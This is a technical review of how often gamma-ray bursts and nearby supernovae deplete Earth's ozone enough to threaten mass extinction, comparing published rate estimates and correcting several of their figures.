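# How often gamma-ray bursts and nearby supernovae endanger life, and what this means for existential risk

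## How an exploding star harms a planet, and what counts as lethal

Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are explosions of stars, powerful enough to damage the atmospheres of planets in other star systems. The most serious damage is the loss of ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The physicist Malvin Ruderman described this danger for supernovae in 1974, and Stephen Thorsett extended it to gamma-ray bursts in 1995. Astronomers have since tried to work out how often such an explosion hits Earth, whether one caused a past mass extinction, and whether they hold back life elsewhere in the Galaxy. People who study existential risk focus more narrowly on how likely an explosion is to wipe out humanity in any given century. All of these estimates depend on how much radiation counts as lethal and to which forms of life.

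### The explosions and their reach

A core-collapse supernova happens when a star more than roughly 8 to 10 times as massive as the Sun runs out of nuclear fuel. Its core collapses, and its outer layers fly off in all directions. *Terrestrial Effects of Nearby Supernovae* (Thomas and Yelland, 2023) puts the energy at 0.5 to 4 × $10^{51}$ erg. An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, and $10^{51}$ ergs is roughly what the Sun gives off in its ten-billion-year life.

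A gamma-ray burst is a flash of gamma rays that lasts from a fraction of a second to several minutes. Long bursts, which last more than about 2 seconds, mostly come from collapsing massive stars. Short bursts are weaker and mostly come from two compact stars, such as neutron stars, that spiral together and merge. Both kinds emit their gamma rays in two narrow jets.

Astronomers came to accept this beaming partly because the most energetic bursts, if they shone equally in every direction, would need more energy than a star can easily supply. *On gamma-ray bursts and their biological effects* (Horvath 2003) puts that energy at about $10^{53}$ erg. With jets, the energy needed is around $10^{51}$ erg, according to *Biological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts*, which is about the same as a supernova. If each jet spreads 5 degrees to either side of its axis, the pair covers about 0.4% of the sky. A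 planet inside one of the jets then receives some 260 times what it would if the same energy went out evenly, while a planet outside them receives almost nothing.

A supernova also puts only a small part of its energy into gamma rays, while a burst releases almost all of its energy that way. Together, these differences mean that a burst could do ozone damage comparable to a supernova's from 500 times farther away, according to *Gamma-Ray Bursts and the Earth* (Thomas, Melott and colleagues, 2005).

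What a planet receives is the fluence, the total radiation energy per unit area. At distance $d$ it is

$$F = \frac{E}{4\pi d^2}$$

where $E$ is the energy the burst would have released had it radiated equally in all directions. The beaming is already inside $E$, so the formula holds for a planet in the path of a jet and needs no separate figure for the jet's width.

An energy of $E = 10^{53.5}$ erg is typical of the bursts that Piran and Jimenez (2014), in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe*, consider most dangerous. A burst of this energy delivers a fluence of 100 kJ/m², or $10^8$ erg/cm², at a distance of $d = 1.6 \times 10^{22}$ cm. This is about 5 kiloparsecs (kpc; one is 3,260 light years), more than half the distance from the Sun to the centre of the Galaxy. Thomas and colleagues put the same fluence at 2 kpc only because they assumed a burst with about one-sixth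 the energy.

### What the radiation does

The atmosphere absorbs nearly all the gamma rays, mostly around 33 km up. Some of the energy reaches the ground as a brief flash of ultraviolet, but *Astrophysical Ionizing Radiation and the Earth* (Melott and Thomas, 2011) estimates that the flash from a 100 kJ/m² burst would cause temporary blindness at most. The lasting harm comes from chemical changes in the atmosphere.

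Gamma rays break apart nitrogen molecules, which make up most of the air and normally react with very little. The loose nitrogen atoms combine with oxygen to form nitric oxide (NO), and the nitric oxide attacks ozone (O₃):

$$\mathrm{N + O_2 \rightarrow NO + O}$$
$$\mathrm{NO + O_3 \rightarrow NO_2 + O_2}$$
$$\mathrm{NO_2 + O \rightarrow NO + O_2}$$

The last reaction gives back the nitric oxide, which can then destroy another ozone molecule. Because the process is catalytic, a fairly small amount of nitrogen oxides can destroy a lot of ozone. The nitrogen oxides also stay in the stratosphere for years, because they leave mainly when air carries them down to the weather layer, where rain washes them out as nitric acid. In the 2005 modelling by Thomas and colleagues, a 100 kJ/m² burst kept global ozone at least 10% below normal for five to seven years, and full recovery took ten to twelve.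 The damage depended mainly on the burst's total energy and was the same whether the burst lasted one second or a thousand.

Ozone normally absorbs about 90% of the Sun's UVB, the band of ultraviolet that does most damage to DNA. With less ozone, more UVB gets through every day. In the standard account, the harm starts with phytoplankton, the drifting microbes that do about half of the planet's photosynthesis. They need sunlight, so they cannot retreat to the depths, and they are too small and transparent to shade their own DNA. If they die, the animals that eat them starve, followed by animals higher up the food chain. At 100 kJ/m², the modelled DNA damage peaked at 16 times the normal global average, and experiments suggest that marine microbes already die in large numbers at twice the normal average.

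Plenty of life would escape the worst effects, though. Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability*, point out that a burst ends long before the planet has turned, so the direct radiation strikes only about half of it. Between a few millimetres and a few metres of water stops the gamma rays, and soil blocks them even better. Both also block ultraviolet, so burrowing animals and deeper-living sea creatures would stay protected during the decade of ozone loss, and nocturnal animals would avoid the sunlight. Winds mix air quickly from east to west but poorly across the equator, so a burst over one pole would leave the other hemisphere's ozone mostly intact.

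Such explosions may also send out cosmic rays, which are fast charged particles. These ionize the air much as gamma rays do, and they produce showers of secondary particles, including muons, that can reach the ground and penetrate the sea. Piran and Jimenez leave cosmic rays out for bursts, arguing that the Galaxy's magnetic field deflects most of them over distances beyond about 1 kpc. For supernovae, cosmic rays may be the main threat. Thomas and Yelland calculate that cosmic rays alone from a supernova 20 parsecs away would remove 62% of the world's ozone. Christoudias, Kirkby and colleagues (2024), in *Earth's atmosphere protects the biosphere from nearby supernovae*, used a fuller model of the Earth system and concluded that the effects would be much milder.

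### How much ozone loss is too much

Melott and Thomas proposed the two thresholds that most later work relies on. A global average ozone loss of about 3% counts as measurable damage, because human pollution has caused a loss of about that size and biologists can detect the effects. A loss of about 30% counts as an "extinction-level event". It would nearly double the UVB at the surface, which they expected to crash the ocean food chain. They did not claim that either number was precise. A later paper that Thomas co-wrote gives them as 5% and 35%, while *X-Ray Luminous Supernovae* (2022) still uses 30%.

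Published accounts of the 2005 modelling differ on how large a burst it takes to destroy 30% of the ozone. At 100 kJ/m², some give a loss of about a third, while Piran and Jimenez give 91%, between 68% at 10 kJ/m² and 98% at 1,000 kJ/m². The original paper resolves this difference, and the table gives the 2005 ozone results, with distances for the $10^{53.5}$ erg burst above.

| Fluence | Distance of the burst | Largest global average loss | Largest loss over any one latitude | Loss at 32 km altitude, one month on |
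|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kJ/m² | 16 kpc | 13–16% | 28–38% | 64% |
| 100 kJ/m² | 5 kpc | 26–40% | 55–74% | 91% |
| 1,000 kJ/m² | 1.6 kpc | 65% | 80% | 98% |

The ranges cover bursts over different latitudes and at different times. The bottom row comes from a single run, at a fluence that Thomas and colleagues thought their model probably could not handle properly.

The global average ozone loss at 100 kJ/m² is therefore about a third. The 91% and 98% are losses at one altitude at one moment, and the 68% seems to be a slip for 64%. Piran and Jimenez wrongly call their three figures "average quantities". Thomas and colleagues had quoted the numbers to illustrate that damage cannot keep growing in proportion to fluence once the ozone at a given height is nearly gone. Lower down, ultraviolet light that penetrates deeper than usual splits oxygen molecules and makes new ozone, which offsets part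 of the loss. As a result, ten times the fluence only about doubles the global loss.

Anchordoqui, Weber and Soriano (2017), in *Is there anybody out there?*, and Sade and colleagues repeat the mistake of treating the three figures as losses of the ozone layer. Sade and colleagues also dismiss a 10 kJ/m² burst as biologically irrelevant, which is much easier to defend for the corrected loss of about 15% than for a loss of 68%, more than twice the extinction-level threshold. The correction does not undermine Piran and Jimenez's choice of 100 kJ/m² as the life-threatening dose, which others copied, because the true average loss at that dose is still close to 30%.

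The threshold is less certain, because later work has weakened the argument that extra ultraviolet would cause starvation. Neale and Thomas (2016), in *Solar irradiance changes and phytoplankton productivity in Earth's ocean*, modelled photosynthesis in the microbes that dominate the open ocean after a 100 kJ/m² burst over the South Pole. Productivity fell by only 2–3% over the full sunlit depth and by 5–7% in the well-mixed surface layer, far short of a food-chain crash. The extra UVB reaches just the top few metres of water, and these microbes are more sensitive to other wavelengths, some of which the brown nitrogen dioxide haze reduces. But the model tracks photosynthesis, and a cell with badly damaged DNA might keep photosynthesizing for a while but never divide. The model also leaves out polar plankton, which recover more slowly from ultraviolet damage.

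Life on land may be at greater risk. In *Solar irradiance changes and photobiological effects at Earth's surface*, Thomas, Neale and Snyder (2015) examined the same burst and found that earlier work had overestimated surface UVB by up to a factor of two, although their estimate of relative DNA damage was similar. The UV Index, on which 11 means extreme risk, reached 29. Crops would probably suffer for several seasons. In the same calculations, the haze dimmed sunlight only briefly and mostly at high southern latitudes, so the climate cooling that was once feared looks less likely. These results make a mass extinction plausible at 30%, but they don't show that one would follow.

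### Extinction, existential catastrophe and sterilization

A burst might cause a mass extinction without causing an existential catastrophe, which is the philosopher Toby Ord's term for an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Even if a large share of the world's species died out, people might survive by staying indoors, covering their skin and changing what they grow. A disease that wiped out only humans would be an existential catastrophe but hardly a mass extinction. Neither event would come close to sterilizing the planet, which means killing everything on it, including the microbes in the deep sea.

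Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017), in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, calculated what sterilization would take. Their test case was the tardigrade, a tiny animal that can survive a few minutes at 150 °C and about a thousand times the radiation dose that kills a person. Water absorbs gamma rays so well that any dose strong enough to kill tardigrades on the ocean floor would boil the sea above them first, so sterilization depends on heat. Warming all the water in Earth's oceans by 100 °C takes $5.6 \times 10^{33}$ erg, and this is a minimum because real heating would be concentrated near the surface.

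A supernova would have to explode within 0.04 parsecs to deliver that much energy, about thirty times closer than the nearest star other than the Sun. For a gamma-ray burst, Sloan and colleagues give a very generous upper limit of 13.8 parsecs. By the fluence formula, that distance implies an $E$ of about $10^{56}$ erg, ten times the energy of the brightest burst Piran and Jimenez allow for. The $10^{53.5}$ erg burst would have to be within about 0.8 parsecs, closer than any star but the Sun. Even with the 13.8-parsec limit, Sloan and colleagues put the chance that a burst sterilizes a given planet at about 3 in 10 billion per billion years.

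One objection is that the explosion might not have to supply all the heat itself, because if it evaporated part of the ocean, the water vapour could trap more heat and set off a runaway greenhouse effect. Sloan and colleagues guess that this would lower the energy needed about a hundredfold. The danger distance would then grow tenfold, to 8 parsecs for the example burst. That is still hundreds of times closer than the 5 kpc at which the same burst delivers 100 kJ/m².

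Researchers often describe the damage in stronger terms than their numbers support. Anchordoqui and colleagues write that any planet receiving more than the critical fluence, which they set at 100 kJ/m², "will have life terminated", although they also cite Sloan and colleagues and accept that the removal of all life is very unlikely. Piran and Jimenez write that 1,000 kJ/m² would wipe out nearly the whole atmosphere, but the modelling they cite covers only ozone. If all the energy of a 100 kJ/m² burst went into the sea, it would warm the oceans by about two millionths of a degree. Most of the explosions described as sterilizing would at worst cause a mass extinction.

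## How often gamma-ray bursts strike, by place in the Galaxy

Every gamma-ray burst on record came from another galaxy, so estimates of how often one hits Earth must start with the rate across the universe and scale it down to one galaxy, then to one planet. The best-known estimate is by Piran and Jimenez, and most later work uses the same threshold of 100 kJ/m². Astronomers usually call a burst above that threshold "lethal", though "extinction-level" is more accurate.

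### From the universe to one planet

The starting point is the luminosity function, which gives the number of bursts of each brightness in a given volume of space. For long bursts, Piran and Jimenez use

$$\phi(L) = n_0 \begin{cases} (L/L^*)^{-1.2} & L < L^* \\ (L/L^*)^{-2.4} & L > L^* \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the peak luminosity, worked out as if the burst shone equally in every direction. The curve bends at the characteristic luminosity $L^* = 10^{52.5}$ erg per second, and $n_0$ is 0.15 bursts per cubic gigaparsec per year (a gigaparsec, Gpc, is a billion parsecs). Faint bursts outnumber bright ones everywhere on the curve, but above $L^*$ the numbers drop much faster.

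This function counts only the bursts whose jets point at Earth. This is the right count, because a planet in the Milky Way is as likely to lie in the jets of a nearby burst as Earth is to lie in the jets of a distant one. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on the width of the jets, which nobody knows well.

To convert luminosity to energy, Piran and Jimenez assume that a long burst lasts 20 seconds and averages half its peak brightness. A burst at $L^*$ then has an energy of $10^{53.5}$ erg, the value used earlier, and delivers 100 kJ/m² at about 5 kpc.

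They next give the Milky Way its share of the universe's bursts. A galaxy of its mass occupies about $10^{-7}$ Gpc³ on average, so they multiply the rate by that volume. They then cut the result to a tenth, because long bursts tend to avoid galaxies as rich in heavy elements as ours. Finally, they assume that bursts occur where the stars are. In their model the stars form a disk that thins out exponentially, by a factor of 2.7 for every 2.15 kpc from the centre. Over a time $T$, a planet at distance $R$ from the centre can then expect this many bursts above a chosen fluence:

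$$N = 0.1\,V\,T \int p(d,R)\,\phi(L)\,\frac{dL}{L^*}$$

The 0.1 is the cut for heavy elements, and $V$ is the volume of $10^{-7}$ Gpc³. A burst of luminosity $L$ delivers the chosen fluence out to a distance $d$, and $p$ is the fraction of the Galaxy's stars that lie within $d$ of the planet. The formula divides by $L^*$ because $\phi$ counts bursts per unit of $L/L^*$. For each luminosity, it multiplies the number of bursts by the fraction of the Galaxy from which they could deliver that fluence to the planet, then adds up the results.

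Most of the danger comes from bursts near $L^*$. If we sort bursts into bins that each cover a doubling of luminosity, the number per bin below $L^*$ falls only as $L^{-0.2}$. The area from which a burst can harm the planet grows in proportion to $L$, so brighter bins contribute more. Above $L^*$, the number per bin falls as $L^{-1.4}$, which eventually outweighs the growing area, and the area also starts to extend beyond the Galaxy, where it adds no more bursts. At Earth's position in this model, a burst at $L^*$ can harm the planet from a region holding about 9% of the Galaxy's stars. At three times $L^*$, the region holds nearly half of them. Bursts between a tenth of $L^*$ and ten times $L^*$ account for roughly nine-tenths of the total danger.

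This helps the estimate, because astronomers know the burst rate best around $L^*$. Bursts also cluster in regions where many stars are forming, but each burst reaches several kiloparsecs, so the clustering averages out over that distance.

### The chances at Earth

Piran and Jimenez give these chances that at least one burst reached Earth with the stated fluence:

| Bursts | Past 0.5 billion years | Past 1 billion years | Past 5 billion years |
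|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 10 kJ/m² | 95% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Long, 100 kJ/m² | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Long, 100 kJ/m², no cut for heavy elements | 90% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Long, 1,000 kJ/m² | 4% | 7% | 25% |
| Short, 100 kJ/m² | 2% | 3% | 14% |

The near-certainties in the top row are less alarming than they look, since 10 kJ/m² destroys only about 15% of the ozone.

The second row combines different rates, because Piran and Jimenez ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the luminosity function, the burst duration and the size of the disk within their uncertainties. No single constant rate fits the row, since a rate that gives a 50% chance in half a billion years gives 75% in one billion and 99.9% in five.

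Averaging over different possible rates makes the chance of at least one burst rise less steeply with time than it would at a single constant rate. For example, if there is a 40% chance that the true rate is 6 bursts per billion years and a 60% chance that it is 0.4, the chance of at least one burst is 49% in half a billion years, 60% in one billion and 92% in five, very close to the published row. If the rate is high, a burst almost certainly happens within the first half-billion years and waiting longer adds little to the chance, but if it is low, even five billion years may pass without one. Short bursts are rare enough that the averaging hardly matters, so their row fits a constant rate of about one per 33 billion years.

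The often-quoted 50% chance of an extinction-level burst in the past half-billion years reflects both the randomness of bursts and uncertainty about their rate. Putting the central value of every input into the formula gives about 0.45 extinction-level bursts per billion years. At that rate, the chance of at least one is 90% over five billion years, which matches the published figure, but only about 20% over the past half-billion. The 50% figure seems to depend heavily on runs in which the rate came out well above its central value.

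### How much do heavy elements protect us?

The cut to a tenth affects the result more than any other single choice in the calculation. Long bursts are expected where metallicity, the share of elements heavier than helium, is low, because a collapsing star needs a fast-spinning core to launch jets. Heavy elements strengthen the wind from a star's surface, which carries spin away.

Piran and Jimenez compared the metallicities of the Milky Way's younger disk stars with those of galaxies where long bursts occur. Because the two ranges overlap by only 5–10%, they cut their estimate of the Milky Way's long-burst rate tenfold, though they could have justified a twentyfold cut. Melott and Thomas had also made a roughly tenfold cut, but they pointed out that metal-rich galaxies sometimes host long bursts.

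Li and Zhang (2015), in *Can Life Survive Gamma-Ray Bursts in the High-Redshift Universe?*, expect 0.93 extinction-level bursts at Earth per 500 million years. This is close to Piran and Jimenez's estimate, even though Li and Zhang raise the rate to account for metallicity and Piran and Jimenez lower it. Li and Zhang raise it because they find that the share of stars with less than 0.4 times the Sun's metallicity is 1.7 times higher in the Milky Way than the average for the nearby universe. They then multiply by 0.27, because the Galaxy forms stars slowly for its size, and assume twice the Galactic volume that Piran and Jimenez do. Overall, they estimate about ten times as many bursts in the Galaxy as Piran and Jimenez. The estimates for Earth are still close, partly because Li and Zhang's luminosity function has fewer of the bright bursts that can do harm from far away.

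The factor of 1.7 is the ratio of two small shares of stars, about 5% in the Milky Way and 3% in the average nearby galaxy, so it would also change a lot if either average shifted slightly.

More recent work has revised the metallicity limit. Disberg, Lankreijer and colleagues (2025), in *The metallicity dependence of long-duration gamma-ray bursts*, modelled star formation across cosmic history and compared the result with observed bursts and their host galaxies. Unlike earlier models, theirs allows for the spread of metallicities inside each galaxy. A sharp limit at about 0.6 times the Sun's metallicity fitted the observations best, and a limit of 0.3 fitted poorly.

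The following estimate for Earth is an inference from their result. A higher metallicity limit includes more of the Milky Way's stars. In Li and Zhang's description of the Galaxy, about 23% of stars fall below 0.6 times solar metallicity. If that share determines how much the burst rate is reduced, as Piran and Jimenez's reasoning suggests, the reduction is about fourfold instead of tenfold.

But a higher limit also makes more stars in other galaxies eligible, while the number of observed bursts stays the same, so each eligible star must produce fewer bursts. Redoing Li and Zhang's comparison at 0.6 times solar lowers their factor from 1.7 to about 1.4. Spinelli, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2020), in *The best place and time to live in the Milky Way*, found the same tendency when they raised the limit from 0.3 to 0.5: the expected number of long bursts at Earth per 500 million years fell from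 1.5 to 1.0. The 2025 result is therefore a good reason to doubt the tenfold cut, but it does little to show that Earth is in more danger than the later models suggest.

The risk also depends on where in the Galaxy the stars that can produce bursts are. *Astrobiological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts in the Milky Way Galaxy* (Gowanlock 2016) simulated the disk in three dimensions under two assumptions about which stars produce bursts, with the same total burst rate today in both. When bursts followed star formation alone, about 35% of stars at the Sun's distance from the centre were hit in the past billion years. The figure fell to about 10% when bursts also required low metallicity, because recent bursts then shifted to the outer disk.

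### Short bursts and a very bright one

Melott and Thomas ranked radiation hazards differently in their 2011 census. They estimated one extinction-level short burst every 300 million years and one long burst every 1.1 billion, or about four bursts per billion years in total. They attributed about two more extinction-level events per billion years to supernovae, and found giant flares from magnetars (highly magnetized neutron stars) too weak to matter. Their short-burst rate is about a hundred times what Piran and Jimenez's figures imply.

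Several assumptions raise Melott and Thomas's estimate of how often short bursts endanger Earth. They started from 40 short bursts per cubic gigaparsec per year, each with about $10^{50}$ erg. By the fluence formula, such a burst delivers 100 kJ/m² at about 90 parsecs. They extended the danger distance to 200 parsecs, making the dangerous area about five times larger, because short bursts emit more energetic gamma rays that penetrate deeper into the ozone layer. They also spread the Galaxy's stars evenly over the disk. In the exponential disk, the Sun's region is sparser, with about a fifth as many stars within 200 parsecs.

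Melott and Thomas called their 2011 result an order-of-magnitude estimate. Li and Zhang, and Spinelli and colleagues, later found that short bursts add little at Earth's position. Neither group corrected for short bursts' more energetic gamma rays, but a fivefold correction would not restore the 2011 ranking.

GRB 221009A, detected in October 2022, poses a more recent challenge. It was more than ten times brighter than any burst recorded before it. Extrapolating from ordinary long bursts, astronomers had estimated that Earth should see one this bright about once every 10,000 years. At that rate, the chance of detecting one in some 50 years of observation would be about 0.5%.

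In *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?*, Finke and Razzaque (2024) propose that GRB 221009A belongs to a separate population with unusually narrow jets, about 0.8 degrees to either side of the axis instead of the usual 6. These bursts would release ordinary amounts of energy but concentrate it much more. One as bright as GRB 221009A might then reach Earth about every 200 years. That burst was 713 million parsecs away. It would deliver 100 kJ/m² from 32 kpc, which is its danger distance, so a similar burst almost anywhere in the Milky Way would be extinction-level if it pointed at Earth.

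A simple version of their calculation gives at least one such event per 100 million years. Allowing for a range of energies and jet widths lowers the rate to about one per 520 million years for any planet in the Galaxy.

This would roughly double some of the estimates for Earth, but the evidence for it is weak. The burst rate comes from one observation, which may have been luck. The model requires such bursts to occur only in the relatively nearby universe, and Finke and Razzaque have no explanation for this. They also assume that the burst rate follows star formation, without reducing it for the Milky Way's metallicity. They estimate that confirming the population at the usual threshold for strong evidence would take about 120 years of watching the sky.

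The table converts the estimates for Earth into expected extinction-level events per billion years.

| Source | What it counts | Events per billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Melott and Thomas | Long bursts | 0.9 |
| Melott and Thomas | Short bursts | 3.3 |
| Piran and Jimenez | Long bursts | 0.5–1.4, depending on the time span |
| Li and Zhang | Long bursts | 1.9 |
| Gowanlock | Long bursts that follow star formation | 0.4 |
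| Gowanlock | Long bursts that need low metallicity | 0.1 |
| Spinelli and colleagues | All bursts and supernovae | 2.6 |
| Finke and Razzaque | Narrow-jet bursts only | 1.9 |

These estimates share much of their data, so their clustering around one or two is weaker evidence than it appears. But Melott and Thomas point out that errors in the rate cause much smaller errors in the expected damage, because ozone loss grows only as about the cube root of the fluence. The same relation makes the count of extinction-level events very sensitive to the threshold. Requiring a 40% ozone loss instead of 30% would cut the count by more than half.

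### Is the edge of the Galaxy safer?

In Piran and Jimenez's model, the danger rises steadily towards the crowded centre of the Galaxy. The chance of an extinction-level burst in the past billion years is above 95% near the centre and falls below 50% only beyond 10 kpc. The abstract gives the radius of the 95% zone as 4 kpc, but the body of the paper gives 2 kpc. The smaller figure is probably right, because they say the zone holds 25% of the stars, and a radius of 4 kpc would include more than half the stars in their disk, while 2 kpc fits.

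They also write that such bursts would hit 40% of the Galaxy's planets in a billion years, which is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. About 90% of the stars in their disk are closer to the centre than Earth is, and so face at least Earth's 60% chance. The total should therefore be above 60%.

Piran and Jimenez conclude that the inner Galaxy is inhospitable and that only the outskirts are safe. Gowanlock's simulations suggest that life could still be most likely to survive in the inner Galaxy, because it has so many stars that more of them escape bursts there than elsewhere, despite the high chance of being hit. Even when bursts followed star formation, about 128 stars per square parsec escaped for a billion years at 2.5 kpc from the Galactic centre, compared with 36 at the Sun's distance.

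The Galaxy formed its stars from the inside out, so heavy elements built up in the centre first and the outer disk is still relatively poor in them. The finding that the outskirts are safe assumes instead that metallicity is the same everywhere. Spinelli and colleagues modelled the uneven build-up. In their model, the outskirts were the safest region until about six billion years ago, though they had few planets. Over the past four billion years, the safest region has been between 2 and 8 kpc from the centre, with at most about one extinction-level event per 500 million years. The outskirts received two to five long bursts in the last 500 million years, while short bursts and supernovae made the innermost 1.5 kpc dangerous.

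The danger in the outskirts depends heavily on the metallicity limit. At 17 kpc, raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.5 times solar increased the count from 2.9 to 7.4 long bursts per 500 million years. The limit favoured by Disberg and colleagues would probably raise it further. Gowanlock's low-metallicity model also shifts the danger outward, but much less, with about 30% of stars at 14 kpc hit in a billion years. The outward shift therefore seems more certain than its size. Results differ even more among models that include other hazards and the supply of planets. *The Habitability of our Evolving Galaxy* (Gowanlock 2018) reviews these models and lists three candidates for the most habitable region: most of the disk, a ring at 7–9 kpc, and the outskirts.

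Earth is at the outer edge of Spinelli and colleagues' safe zone, with about 1.3 expected events in 500 million years. That makes a burst at some point in that period unsurprising, but it leaves a 27% chance that none happened, and it doesn't link a burst to any particular extinction. So it doesn't confirm, as they say it does, that a burst played a leading role in the late Ordovician mass extinction, about 445 million years ago.

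Baba, Tsujimoto and Saitoh (2024), in *Solar System Migration Points to a Renewed Concept*, argue from the Sun's composition that it formed about 5 kpc from the Galactic centre and drifted outward. Extinction-level bursts were about three times as common there as they are near the Sun today, and the Sun may have faced those conditions for up to two billion years. A burst rate estimated for Earth's present position is therefore a reasonable guide to the last 500 million years, but a poorer guide to the last five billion.

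### Other galaxies and earlier times

Piran and Jimenez extend their argument to the rest of the universe. They consider a galaxy safe if its metallicity is at least a third of the Sun's, which keeps long bursts rare, and its disk is larger than 4 kpc, which leaves room for outskirts with few bursts. Only galaxies with more than about ten billion solar masses of stars meet both criteria, and these are about a tenth as numerous as the most common kind. They therefore claim that life can exist in only about 10% of galaxies. However, these large galaxies hold most of the stars.

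They also claim that life like Earth's was impossible before redshift 0.5, about five billion years ago. (Redshift measures how much the universe's expansion has stretched light on its way here, so a higher redshift means an earlier time.) Long bursts were more common then, and galaxies were two to four times smaller in radius, so fewer planets were out of range.

Li and Zhang tested this claim against more than two million observed galaxies, and simulated others to correct for those that surveys miss. They counted a galaxy as safe if a planet at the radius enclosing half its stars would be hit by an average of less than one extinction-level burst per 500 million years. By that standard, 99% of nearby galaxies are safe. The share is still about 50% at redshift 1.5, more than nine billion years ago, and about 10% at redshift 3. The test is fairly strict, since even the Milky Way fails it,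 with an average of 2.9 bursts per 500 million years at that radius.

The dispute is mostly about what life can withstand. Piran and Jimenez treat a single extinction-level burst in the past billion years as enough to make signs of life unlikely today. Li and Zhang reply that Earth faces about one such burst every 500 million years and still produced humans, and that complex life recovered within 65 million years of the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody knows whether a burst ever hit Earth. The recovery from other mass extinctions is better evidence. Because a 100 kJ/m² burst would leave much of life alive, that recovery counts strongly against the claim that bursts ruled out life before redshift 0.5.

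Even small galaxies may have had long periods with few dangerous explosions. Ciabattini, Salvadori and Testi (2025), in *Are Local Group Dwarf Spheroidal Galaxies the First Safe Planet-hosting Environments?*, studied eleven dwarf galaxies near the Milky Way. The faintest formed most of their stars about 13 billion years ago and then stopped, so most of their explosions soon ended too. More than 80% of their stars have stayed out of range ever since. They are much less certain to have planets, because they contain so few heavy elements. If rocky planets can form around stars with a tenth of the Sun's iron or less, 0.1–10% of the stars in these dwarf galaxies may have had planets that went unharmed for over a billion years. If planets need about a quarter of the Sun's iron, the faintest galaxies would have none.

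## Nearby supernovae and the risk to humanity per century

Supernovae are much more common than gamma-ray bursts, but most are harmless because only very close ones can do serious damage. The risk therefore depends on how often massive stars explode near the Sun and how close an explosion must be to be dangerous.

### How often a star explodes nearby

Astronomers can estimate the rate of nearby core-collapse supernovae by counting the hot, bright, short-lived stars that produce them. Quintana, Wright and Martínez García (2025), in *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc*, mapped 24,706 hot stars, many of them too light to explode. They then simulated a population of stars of all masses and ages, scaled it to match the count, and tallied the explosions, which gave 16.5 to 20.6 supernovae per million years within 1 kpc. The lower figure assumes that stars above 30 solar masses collapse without exploding.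 Within 20 parsecs of the Sun, they estimate 2.0 to 2.5 supernovae per billion years.

That last step is puzzling. If we spread their 20.6 explosions evenly over the disk within 1 kpc, using the disk thickness they measured, a sphere of 20 parsecs around the Sun gets about 1 per billion years. They took their method from Fields, Melott and colleagues (2020), in *Supernova Triggers for End-Devonian Extinctions*, who start from the rate for the whole Galaxy:

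$$\Gamma = \mathcal{R}\,\frac{r^3}{3R_0^2h_0}\,e^{-R_\odot/R_0}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the Galactic rate, $r$ is the distance of interest and $R_\odot = 8.7$ kpc is the Sun's distance from the centre. The disk's density falls exponentially, with a scale length of $R_0 = 2.9$ kpc and a scale height of $h_0 = 0.1$ kpc. Assuming one Galactic supernova every 30 years, Fields and colleagues get about 4 per billion years within 20 parsecs. But Quintana and colleagues find only 0.4 to 0.5 Galactic supernovae per century, for which the formula gives 0.6 to 1 per billion years, depending on the disk thickness. Both calculations give less than half the published figure, and the difference remains unexplained.

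Quintana and colleagues' Galactic rate is also low compared with other estimates. Raffelt, Janka and Fiorillo (2025), in *Neutrinos from core-collapse supernovae*, put it at 1 to 3 per century. Part of the gap comes from how the model treats the inner Galaxy, where dust hides the stars. Assuming a smaller central hole in the disk raises their total by about half. The local count matters more for Earth and doesn't depend on the inner Galaxy. A range of 1 to 4 supernovae per billion years within 20 parsecs seems fair, and the star count supports the lower end.

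### How near is too near

The number of supernovae within a given distance grows with the cube of that distance, so the estimated rate of dangerous supernovae depends more on how close one must be to endanger life than on the star count. Older work put this distance at 8 to 10 parsecs. Thomas and Yelland argue for 20 parsecs, which multiplies the rate by 8 to 16. The table shows the effect for two of the rates above.

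| Danger distance | Chance per century, if 2.5 per billion years within 20 pc | Chance per century, if 1 per billion years within 20 pc |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pc | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 160 million |
| 10 pc | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 80 million |
| 20 pc | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 30 pc | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 3 million |

The case for 20 parsecs is based on cosmic rays. Earlier modellers scaled up the normal background of cosmic rays, whereas Thomas and Yelland calculated how the particles would spread through a tangled magnetic field. Besides the 62% ozone loss at 20 parsecs, they found losses of 17% at 50 parsecs and 2% at 100. The loss would last for centuries to millennia, compared with about a decade after a gamma-ray burst.

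The most uncertain part of this estimate is the magnetic field between the supernova and the Sun. A field line running straight from the supernova to the Sun would channel far more particles to Earth, while a field lying across the path would block most of them. Thomas and Yelland accept that the danger distance could be anything from 4 to 160 parsecs. The rate of dangerous supernovae scales with the cube of that distance, so the range spans a factor of 64,000 in the rate, though they think the upper extreme would require a very special arrangement of the field. Christoudias and colleagues found milder effects, which would reduce the danger distance.

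Some supernovae could also do harm through X-rays. If a star sheds a lot of gas before it explodes, the blast runs into that gas and glows in X-rays for months or years. X-rays stop higher in the atmosphere than gamma rays, so *X-Ray Luminous Supernovae* sets the extinction-level fluence at 400 kJ/m² instead of 100, and still finds danger distances of 20 to 50 parsecs for the brightest cases. Its rate calculation assumes 30 parsecs for all Type IIn supernovae, the class most prone to this X-ray emission, which makes up about 7% of core-collapse supernovae. The measured X-rays alone imply a shorter distance for most of the ten Type IIn supernovae in its sample. Two reached about 30 parsecs and five fell short of 8, although telescopes probably missed some of the emission.

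How much X-ray-bright supernovae add to the total risk depends on how far away ordinary supernovae are dangerous. If ordinary supernovae are dangerous out to 20 parsecs, and the 7% that are X-ray-bright are dangerous out to 30, the total rises by only about a sixth. If ordinary supernovae are dangerous only out to 10 parsecs, the X-ray-bright ones nearly triple the total.

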